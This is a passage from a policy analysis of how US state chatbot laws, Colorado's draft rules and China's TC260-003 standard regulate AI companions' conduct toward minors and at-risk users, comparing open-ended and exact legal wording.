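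Someone also has to choose the limit, which can't be derived from statistics. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held for a service with 100 million weekly users, about 150,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If each had one risky conversation, a chatbot that just met a limit of 0.1% would give harmful replies to 150 people a week. A limit of 0.001% would reduce that to one or two, but a tester would need at least 300,000 trials without a harmful reply to show that a chatbot met it.

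## What do the US chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 specify, and what do they leave open?

None of the main American chatbot laws seems to set a maximum rate of harmful replies, although states have enacted at least 18 chatbot laws. State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In August, Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, five of them from 2025. Since then, California has enacted SB 1119 (Adam's Law) and New York has enacted S9051B.

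Twelve states have laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots. In September 2026, only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other nine take effect in 2027.

### Which chatbots count?

An operator first has to determine whether a law covers its chatbot, and the answer can differ between states. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) describes three ways of defining a companion chatbot: by its capabilities, its behavior, or its intended use. Some laws are broader and cover nearly any system that holds a conversation.

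| Law or bill | What brings a chatbot under it | Does a general-purpose chatbot count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 and Adam's Law | It can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably, if it remembers past conversations |
| New York's 2025 law | It behaves like a companion, for example by remembering users or starting emotional conversations | Depends on its features |
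| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Its makers design or market it for companionship | Perhaps not, if they sell it as an assistant |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | It simulates human conversation | Almost certainly |
| New York's S9051B | It gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

California's definition of a companion chatbot can cover products that nobody designed for companionship. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a chatbot can qualify if it is able to recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. A homework helper that remembers earlier sessions and will comfort a lonely pupil could therefore qualify.

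California exempts a bot that a business uses "only for customer service", but it is unclear whether this covers the many such bots that will also chat about other things. It exempts a video game character only if the character cannot discuss certain subjects, including mental health and self-harm. A game developer who connects a character to a general-purpose model without adding restrictions would probably lose the exemption.

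New York's S9051B exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". That is hard to guarantee for any product built on a language model, because users can often get the model to discuss other topics.

### Duties an engineer can build from the text

All 12 companion chatbot laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and many specify how often. In Colorado, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island, the chatbot must repeat the notice to all users every three hours. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington shorten the interval to one hour for minors, and Hawaii also requires hourly notices for minors. An operator could probably satisfy most of these rules by reminding all users every hour.

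Even this kind of duty can be unclear. Under SB 243, an operator must tell an adult that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. This ambiguity does little harm because an unnecessary notice has almost no downside. Caution has much greater downsides when an operator has to decide which users are suicidal.

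Adam's Law adds some stricter numerical limits, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). By default, a child may use an operator's companion chatbots for one hour per session and two hours per day, counted across all of them. Push notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. Most of what an engineer has to build is clear, but the engineer still has to decide whether a child who leaves after 55 minutes and returns five minutes later has started a new session.

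However, the new law is less exact than the old one about reminders for minors. It deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder and instead requires a notice that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's chatbot laws will apparently require no regular reminder for minors and no reasonable measures against sexual content.

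### Reasonable measures

Most of the rules about what a chatbot may say to a minor require operators to take reasonable measures. SB 243 required such measures only against sexual content. Later laws also require them against emotional dependence and against rewards or points that keep children talking.

Adam's Law lists 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are fairly easy to recognise, such as a chatbot claiming to be human or expressing romantic interest in a child. Others depend heavily on judgment:

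- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- praising the child in a way that is "disproportionate to the context".

If a 14-year-old writes, "You're the only one who gets me," the law doesn't specify whether it is better for the chatbot to reply that it is always there to listen or to immediately suggest talking to somebody else. The first reply may encourage reliance, but the second may make the child feel rejected and stop talking.

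It also doesn't specify how often a measure has to work. An operator that added safety instructions like those in SAFE-Teen would clearly have taken a measure. A court might still find the remaining 15% failure rate on emotional dependence unreasonable, particularly if competitors did better at little extra cost.

This kind of duty suits a product whose replies vary. Compliance depends on the operator's effort, so one bad reply in a million conversations does not automatically break the law. The same wording can also require more of operators each year as better safeguards become available.

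### Standards borrowed from elsewhere

A legislature can avoid writing detailed rules by referring to a profession or another law that already has them. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when they decide how the chatbot should intervene further with a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. The law addresses a case that a simple referral rule misses, but leaves clinicians to work out what the chatbot should do.

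Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues call Hawaii's law the only other one of the 12 that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but California had already used the same phrase in SB 243. The phrase excludes some methods, and the law firm ZwillGen reads it as a sign that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. It is less useful to an operator choosing between two classifiers that both have published evidence.

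Laws can borrow definitions from other sources, which works well when those definitions are settled. California and New York both take their definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal criminal statute. Adam's Law defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", which an operator can look up.

Clinical best practice for chatbots is less settled. Guidance for human clinicians assumes that they can see the patient, arrange another appointment or call a colleague. Psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed most about the severe cases. An operator in Oregon could hire good clinicians, follow their advice, and later face an expert witness who would have advised differently. Tests such as VERA-MH may eventually provide a common reference, but Oregon's law, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, doesn't name one.

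### Bans on what a chatbot can do

Connecticut instead bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. One of these is offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

Read literally, almost no chatbot could pass, because no amount of testing can rule out a harmful reply.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" make the ban more practical, but they could discourage testing. An operator that tests thoroughly will find rare failures and can hardly claim that it did not foresee them. A court could remove this disincentive by asking what a careful operator would have discovered.

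A court could also read "capable of" more narrowly, as a ban on offering features such as a romantic role-play mode. An operator could then comply by removing those features. Until somebody settles the meaning, the safest choices are to exclude minors or give them a chatbot that can say very little.

### What would an auditor check under Adam's Law?

Adam's Law brings back the independent audits that legislators had dropped from SB 243. For operators that admit children, the process works roughly as follows:

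1. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator assesses four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination.
2. It documents its tests and cites the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.
3. It takes measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found, and publishes a child safety policy.
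4. An independent auditor examines its controls by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a later product, and then every two years.

The second step is useful because public benchmarks have weaknesses, and the rule on modified chatbots is useful because test results go out of date. If the assessment finds that a substantial modification raises the risk to children, the operator needs another audit before releasing it.

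The law is less clear about what the auditor should compare the chatbot with. An auditor can check the default settings against the law itself, for example by opening a child's account and waiting an hour to see whether the session ends. For emotional reliance or excessive praise, there is no number to check. The auditor's report must describe whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply, and what testing it did. The law gives the auditor access to documents but doesn't require the auditor to send the chatbot any messages.

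A companion law requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must also tell the state which standards they apply, and the law gives ISO and NIST standards as examples. Neither NIST's risk framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a limit on harmful replies, so an auditor who relied on them could end up checking whether a company had followed its own rules.

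An auditor could still expose a company that wrote a crisis protocol and never put it into effect. But an operator with weak rules and good records might get a better report than one with ambitious rules that it sometimes broke. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

The April version of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to adopt regulations, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law omits that requirement, as well as the annual public report on audits that earlier versions included. Operators send the attorney general an audit summary and publish a shorter one, and the attorney general can obtain the full audit report only "for cause". Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue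 need no audit before 2032, which probably exempts many smaller companion apps until then.

The crisis protocol is more specific than the one in SB 243. If the operator determines that a child faces a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. The operator should not notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child.

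This exception protects a teenager who is in danger from a parent, at least on paper, because an operator that is unsure can offer the crisis line. But under a separate section, which does not repeat the exception, an operator that knows a child has seriously self-harmed must notify a parent "if practicable". The duty to respond to an imminent threat also depends on the operator's own determination, so a company with a high classifier threshold would have to act less often.

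### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that operators may not offer to minors. Nearly everyone would support some of these bans. The law bars features that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, that produce sexually explicit material, or that encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid seeking help. It also bars features that deceive children about the chatbot being a machine or that put engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

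The remaining six could affect ordinary conversations.

| What the feature may not do | An ordinary reply that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| Suggest that the chatbot is a human, living or feeling character, even a fictional one | Playing Juliet so that a pupil can rehearse Romeo |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "As your maths tutor, I'd start with question 3" |
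| Present something as the chatbot's personal opinion, even when the user asks for it | Saying which of two essay openings it prefers |
| Flatter the user | "Great question!" |
| Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | Asking a pupil who needs help with a eulogy how they are coping |
| Use health or personal information from a previous session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Leaving nuts out of a recipe because the child mentioned an allergy last week |

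In an interview for *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, similarly told LaCasse that she found it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Two of the bans might make it harder to protect a suicidal teenager. If a 16-year-old mentions on Monday that they have lost their job, and on Thursday asks where to buy a rope, a careful chatbot would connect the two messages and ask whether the user is safe. Under S9051B, the information from Monday is too old to use, and the question about the user's safety might count as unsolicited emotional content.

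S9051B leaves in place New York's 2025 law, which requires operators to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help. But S9051B contains no explicit safety exception to either ban, so a cautious engineer might remove a question that asks a child about suicide, even though a court would probably not punish the company for asking it. Adam's Law avoids the memory problem by allowing the chatbot to remember information "necessary to ensure the child's safety".

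One argument for New York's approach is that a ban can be easier to enforce than a duty to take reasonable measures. If a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that it is her boyfriend, the attorney general can present the transcript and need not show that the company's efforts fell short. The law also protects children whose age the operator doesn't know, because the operator must withhold the listed features from every user in New York until it has determined by an approved method that the user is not a minor. Adults who never go through an age check will therefore get the restricted version too.

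The three main laws in California and New York also differ in who can enforce them and how much a violation costs.

| Law | In force | Who can sue | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
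| | | Children harmed by certain violations, or their parents | Actual damages |
| S9051B | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |

S9051B doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each flattering reply counted separately, 1,000 of them could cost an operator $25 million, but if the feature that produced them counted as a single violation, the maximum would be $25,000.

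### Could Congress or the courts override these laws?

No federal law or court ruling appears to have overridden a state chatbot law by early December 2026. Congress has come closer to setting a federal minimum than to removing the state rules. On 29 June the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, which would require parental controls for AI chatbots, among other things. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a compromise lets states keep stricter laws, but that several senators opposed the bill.

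The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) warns that the bill could displace state rules. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

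President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI more generally. In December 2025, his supporters on this issue apparently failed to add such a restriction to a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Skadden explains that an executive order that month sought to override most state AI laws but left lawful child safety protections to the states. That exception would not obviously protect the parts of these laws that apply to adults, such as SB 243's crisis protocol.

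Free speech challenges may be the greater threat. The closest precedents concern social media:

- In November 2025, a federal court temporarily blocked a Colorado law that made websites show state-approved warnings. NetChoice (2025), the trade group that brought the case, argued that the state was compelling companies to speak.
- A month later, another federal court blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can be harmful, as Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports. The judge found that the ban covered a substantial amount of protected speech.

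The Arkansas ruling suggests that New York's law may be vulnerable, because it also bans features and covers a great deal of harmless conversation. The Colorado ruling shows that exact wording does not protect a law from this kind of challenge. Still, a notice that a chatbot is an AI states a simple fact, which should be easier to defend than a warning about the effects of social media. Both rulings were also preliminary.

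### How exact should the wording be?

The case for open wording is that methods improve faster than legislatures can amend laws. A law that requires "evidence-based methods" will probably require a better detector in 2030 than in 2026, without another vote. If legislators had required keyword filters in 2023, operators might still have to run filters that miss the question about the rope. Exact rules can also be wrong from the start. California repealed its three-hour reminder requirement 11 months after enacting it, and New York's 12-hour memory rule could remove information about a child's allergy from a chatbot's memory.

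One argument for precise rules is that a company that may have to pay $25,000 per violation should be able to find out beforehand what counts as one. When a rule is vague, large companies can hire lawyers and clinicians to make an educated guess, but a small developer may have to copy a competitor or leave the state. Precise rules also make equal treatment more likely, because two judges will rarely disagree about whether an hour has passed, though they may disagree about whether the same safeguard was reasonable. Such rules are also cheaper to enforce, since a prosecutor can test a time limit in an afternoon, while proving that a company's measures were unreasonable may take years and several expert witnesses.

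A law can be strict even if its wording is open. The KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and critics call this too weak. Many of them prefer a Senate bill that would impose a "duty of care", meaning a duty to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Neither phrase specifies what engineers should build, but the critics want a broader and heavier obligation, and they trust courts to work out what it requires.

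Legislators can use both exact and open-ended wording in the same law. Exact wording works well for the ordinary software around the model, such as timers, memory settings and links to a crisis line, where mistakes are easy to see and correct. It works less well for the chatbot's replies, because legislators cannot foresee most conversations. For replies, a law could set a general duty and name a test with a pass mark that someone else keeps up to date.

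Neither Adam's Law nor S9051B does this. New York's attorney general may write rules to clarify the 12 bans but doesn't have to, and the bans take effect on 1 January 2027 even if no rules are ready.

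## What happens when a regulator writes the details itself?

A regulator can clarify a law's open-ended wording before anyone faces a penalty. Colorado's attorney general has started to do this for chatbots, mostly by listing the factors his office will weigh. Chinese regulators rely more on numbers, such as how many test questions a provider needs and what share of the replies must be acceptable.

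### Colorado's law and its timetable

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, on 29 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and report to the attorney general every year. For minors, they must also take "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and "reasonable measures" against replies that simulate emotional dependence.

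The law does not require Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to write rules about chatbots. He chose to do so to make the duties clearer, according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a page on his office's website. His department published a draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. No final version appears to have been public by early December, less than a month before the rules were due to take effect.

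The interim draft kept the 1 January start date. The details below come from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, so some wording and numbering may have changed since.

### What counts as technically feasible?

Rule 11.3 lists seven things that the department will consider when it decides whether an operator took technically feasible measures against sexual content:

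1. whether others in the industry already use comparable safeguards;
2. whether technology on the market could substantially reduce the risk;
3. whether an alternative could reduce it, including major changes to the chatbot or a decision not to release it;
4. whether technical advances call for a fresh look at an earlier decision;
5. whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors, rechecked them after updates, and promptly fixed weaknesses;
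6. whether it monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports;
7. whether it has records of what it tested, what failed, which alternatives it considered, and why nothing more was feasible.

Suppose a small companion app has no filter for sexual content, although several companies sell such filters and most competitors use one. The operator would do badly on the first two factors. If it argued that no filter works with its unusual model, the department could reply under the third factor that the operator should have used another model or kept minors out.

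The third factor matters most because, without it, a company could build a product that is hard to make safe and then use the easiest excuse, that safety was not feasible.

The list is less helpful to an operator whose chatbot has a good filter but still gives one sexual reply in every 10,000 conversations with minors. The operator would have to keep testing and fixing the chatbot, but the draft does not specify a failure rate at which it could stop. The department also does not say how much each factor counts, so an operator with excellent records and a mediocre filter cannot tell how it would compare with one that has mediocre records and an excellent filter.

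The first factor could raise the standard over time, because a safeguard that one company introduces becomes evidence against competitors that lack it. It could also keep the standard low, because an operator can justify not having a safeguard by pointing out that nobody in the industry has tried it.

### What counts as reasonable?

Rule 11.4 covers emotional dependence. Its factors are similar, but the department also names six kinds of behaviour that an operator's tests should look for. The chatbot should not:

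- suggest that it is human;
- claim to be in a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor;
- encourage a child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults, or to put the chatbot before them;
- encourage a child to keep the conversations secret;
- present itself as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child;
- express loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking.

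An engineer could turn this list into test conversations in a week. The list also helps in judging replies to a 14-year-old who writes, "You're the only one who gets me." A chatbot that agrees has clearly done what the fifth item describes. The reply "I'm always here to listen" is harder to classify. It is kind and doesn't claim that the chatbot is unique, but a child could still take it as an invitation to rely on the chatbot.

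The draft leaves out most of the test's design. It doesn't define "periodic" or "realistic", and it doesn't specify how many conversations to run, how long they should be, or who should judge them. It also sets no pass mark. An operator whose chatbot still failed 15% of the time, as in SAFE-Teen, would have to look for improvements but couldn't tell from the draft whether 15% was acceptable for now.

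Even so, these factors give operators a better reason to test than Connecticut's ban on "reasonably foreseeable" harm does. In Colorado, an operator that finds a failure and promptly corrects it has evidence in its own favour. The test result becomes evidence against the operator if it ignores the failure, which seems right.

### A notice that an inspector can measure

The rules for telling users that they are talking to an AI are much more exact. When a minor uses a product with a screen, Rule 10.2 requires the operator to show a notice that stays visible throughout the conversation without scrolling or clicking. Its text must be at least as large as any other text on the interface. If the product has no screen, the operator must play the notice louder than the conversation.

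For adults, the notice must appear at the start of the first conversation each day and then at least every three hours, unless the operator displays it permanently. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks.

Anyone with a phone can check most of this in a few minutes, but exact wording can produce odd results. An app with its name in very large letters across the top would need an equally large notice, which might leave little room for the conversation on a small screen. The operator could avoid this by making the name smaller.

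The department also tried to define when a conversation ends, which matters for the three-hour count. Under the draft, a continuous interaction persists "regardless of temporary pauses" and can span several threads or chatbot characters. A user therefore cannot restart the count by opening a new chat, but an engineer still has to decide whether a two-hour pause is temporary.

### Crisis protocols and the annual report

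California's SB 243 required "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation without naming any. Colorado's draft defines the phrase. A method must be supported by empirical research and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag). The draft also names examples, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions.

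This would probably exclude an untested list of keywords. But the named examples are mainly tools for asking a person questions, whereas an operator usually wants to know whether to ask at all. A classifier run on ordinary conversations could still qualify if researchers had validated it. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so a classifier that misses a fifth of the people at risk could count as evidence-based if someone had measured its performance.

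The annual report required by Rule 13.3 is clearly better than California's. SB 243 requires operators to report the number of crisis referrals, which is hard to interpret on its own. Rule 13.3 adds the total number of conversations and "referral accuracy", the share of referrals that went to users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The three classifier thresholds discussed earlier illustrate what these figures would show. The example again assumes a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, and now also assumes one conversation per user.

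| Threshold | Referrals reported | Referral accuracy reported | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51,410 | 2.9% | 15 |
| Middle | 11,410 | 12.5% | 75 |
| High | 3,197 | 37.5% | 300 |

A reader could now see that the low threshold produces many false alarms, and would not conclude that 51,410 people were in crisis. But the operator with the high threshold gets the best accuracy figure, even though it misses 20 times as many people as the operator with the low one. If officials or journalists ranked companies by referral accuracy, they would reward companies for failing to identify people in crisis.

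The missing figure is the share of at-risk users who received a referral. Operators must describe how they find and measure failures to detect a crisis, and report the metrics they use. But they can choose those metrics, so the results may not be comparable. Measuring missed cases is also expensive, because clinicians have to read conversations that the classifier did not flag. The department could require this review for a random sample of a fixed size.

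The draft suggests 12 things an operator could describe about its crisis protocol, including the thresholds for sending a case to a human reviewer, how it handles ambiguous signs, and how it distinguishes real risk from figurative language. A company that answered all 12 would have to decide what its chatbot does when a user writes "I am tired of everything". The 12 items are only examples, though, and the department does not prescribe any of the answers.

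The draft gives the department more power to check operators' reports than California gave its Office of Suicide Prevention. The department may request documents, records or a demonstration to verify any part of a report, and the operator has 30 days to comply. A demonstration would let an official watch the product respond, though it isn't an independent test.

Operators must submit the first report by 1 July 2027, but it must cover calendar year 2027, which will be only half over. The department can easily correct this mistake, and finding such mistakes is one purpose of publishing a draft.

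### Age checks, where a technical standard was ready

Most of the duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so the age check is important. It is also the only chatbot duty in the draft for which the department could adopt a technical standard about the safeguard itself. (The draft also adopts a standard for accessible web pages.) Under Rule 9.2, a method counts as "generally accepted" if it satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age assurance systems. The department incorporated Part 1, which dates from 2025.

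Rule 9.2 lists other acceptable methods, such as matching an identity document to a live photo, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only that the user is an adult. An operator may not make a government identity document the only option, nor may it rely solely on the age a user types in, which was all that Italy's regulator required of ChatGPT's first age gate in 2023.

Even a method that follows the ISO standard must meet nine further requirements. One is that it be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors, with accuracy rates "in line with industry standard rates". Part 1 of the standard describes the properties an age assurance system should have, but it does not set a required accuracy rate, so a chatbot operator has to find out what other companies achieve.

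The accuracy of an age check depends on the method, the users and how errors are counted. In 2024, NIST published tests of six programs that estimate a person's age from a photo. On several million visa application photos, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years. The best program in 2014 was off by 4.3 years. Newer programs may do better, but selfies taken in a dark bedroom are harder to judge than visa photos.

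The number of children who would pass as adults depends on how the errors are spread, as well as on their average of 3.1 years. The next table assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's real age. It shows the chance that the program would accept each person as an adult if the operator required an estimated age of at least 18, or at least 25 to leave a margin for error.

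| Real age | Accepted if the estimate must be 18 or more | Accepted if the estimate must be 25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The same program would let through nearly a third of 16-year-olds or almost none of them, depending on a setting that the draft does not specify. The stricter setting sends 90% of 20-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds to another check, perhaps one that requires a document. Real errors are less regular and vary between groups of people, but letting fewer minors through still means sending more adults to another check.

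In its explanation of the draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law defends its flexibility by saying that age estimation is changing fast. That is a good reason not to name a single method, but a weaker reason not to set an error rate, because a regulator could require that no more than 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds pass as adults and let companies choose how to meet that limit.

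After a few years, the department might be able to use the annual reports to calculate how accurately the industry tells adults from minors. Operators must report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. These figures will include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so an operator that rarely rechecked its estimates would appear more accurate than it was.

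Operators must reassess a user's age when new signs appear, including in conversations, where the user might mention ninth-grade homework. The same rule allows them to collect only the data necessary for checking age. A company that scans every conversation for childish topics could argue that it is reassessing age as required, while a privacy lawyer could argue that it is collecting more data than necessary.

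### Objections from companies and from parents

Business groups mainly complained about time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The department had offered only a statement in its cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

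Crenshaw objected that this statement does not define those violations or bind later enforcement decisions. He has a point, especially since Weiser was running for governor and his term as attorney general ends in January 2027. His successor could take a stricter view. But companies have known the law's basic duties since May, and a careful operator would already be doing much of what the draft describes, such as testing a chatbot before releasing it to children.

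In the Chamber's earlier letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for "objective indicators" of emotional dependence and a clear line between dependence and permitted role-play, companionship and emotional support. Rule 11.4 partly meets this request by listing six behaviours, but it does not specify how much comfort a chatbot may give a lonely child.

Two of his other requests are weaker because the draft already met them. He asked the department to list factors for judging whether measures are reasonable or feasible, and to let operators replace the three-hour reminder with a permanent notice. His complaint about the reports is stronger, because they require a lot of detail from a small company. He proposed scaling them to the operator's size. The draft sorts operators into five tiers by monthly users, but it requires the same information from the smallest tier as from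 the largest.

In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the law. One of their concerns was exemptions. The draft narrows the exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" by tying it to bounded tasks, such as answering a billing question. A menu-based bot qualifies only if it cannot hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm or produce sexual content.

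To keep its billing bot exempt under that condition, a company might stop the bot from responding at all when a customer mentions suicide. A fixed message with a crisis number should not count as a conversation, and the department could prevent this by saying so.

Parents objected to the phrase "technically feasible" in the law. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, quotes Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after becoming addicted to social media. Schott said the phrase gave the industry "a get-out-of-jail card". She and other parents fear that companies will simply decide that a safeguard is not feasible.

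The law's supporters read the same words almost the opposite way. Healthier Colorado (2026), the advocacy group that led work on the bill, argues that the only test is whether a measure is technically possible, regardless of cost. The draft gives this reading some support because it lists cost as a factor for age checks but not for technically feasible measures. The group also says that each violation carries a $20,000 penalty, with no cap on the total.

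Under the draft, companies also lose the final decision, since the department judges feasibility and can conclude that the operator should not have released the product. Parents would still have reason to worry that companies may exploit the open wording, because the department would rely heavily on tests and records that the company produced, and a company knows far more about its own model than a state lawyer does. Businesses dislike the open wording too, because officials may exploit it.

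### China's numbers

China's 2023 measures on generative AI were as vague as Colorado's statute. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee added detail in a technical document called TC260-003. Providers of services that could sway public opinion use it to prepare the security assessment they need before launch. A national standard that follows the same approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Both documents are formally voluntary, but a provider that wants approval has a strong reason to follow them.

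TC260-003 lists 31 risks and sets minimum figures for each stage of the work.

| Item | Minimum size | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that people check by hand | 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 words | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 in each test | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 in each test | At least 95% refused |
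| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 in each test | At most 5% refused |

This level of detail gives an engineer much of what Colorado's draft lacks. A provider knows how many questions to write and when it has passed, and two officials who use the same questions and judges should usually reach the same verdict. The numbers also make it harder for a company to claim that a few reassuring conversations count as a test.

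The requirement in the last row is particularly useful because a chatbot that refused every question would fail it. China therefore limits unnecessary refusals, which none of the main American laws appears to do.

### What the numbers miss

The pass marks are lenient for dangerous subjects. A chatbot can pass the general test with 100 unacceptable replies out of 1,000, even if all 100 concern the same danger.

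Self-harm has no category of its own among the 31 risks and fits best under harm to physical and mental health. A provider must include at least 20 questions on that risk in its bank of 2,000. If it writes only 20, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. The chatbot could answer all ten badly, lose one percentage point, and still pass comfortably.

A regulator could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each serious risk and requiring far more questions about it. With 20 questions, a chatbot could get a perfect score and still have a failure rate of about 14%.

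The provider can also write its own questions and run the assessment itself, or hire someone to do it. A provider that wants to pass can choose easy questions within each category. Requiring a certain number of questions does not ensure that they resemble what a distressed user would write, and single questions miss dangers that build up over a long conversation.

Chinese regulators have begun to address long chatbot conversations. In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The draft would require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. If a user explicitly said they intended to kill themselves, a human would have to take over the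 conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Any final version may have different figures.

The two-hour reminder is easy to build. The human takeover is also specific, but it could be very hard to staff. At the rate of risk OpenAI estimated, staff at a service with 100 million weekly users might have to take over up to 150,000 conversations a week. The provider would also have to rely on an imprecise classifier to find those conversations, and the draft set no error rate for it.

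### Safety or censorship?

China's numerical requirements serve censorship as well as safety, as the distribution of test questions shows. The first group of risks in TC260-003 covers violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. It also includes dangers that most countries would recognise, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred. A provider must write at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks in this group, or 400 in total, compared with 20 for harm to physical and mental health.

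The questions a chatbot should refuse need only cover this group and discrimination, so a provider could meet the minimum without including one question from a suicidal user. The limit on refusals is useful but also partly political, because the questions a chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture. A chatbot that avoids these subjects altogether can fail, so the provider has to train it to discuss them in an acceptable way.

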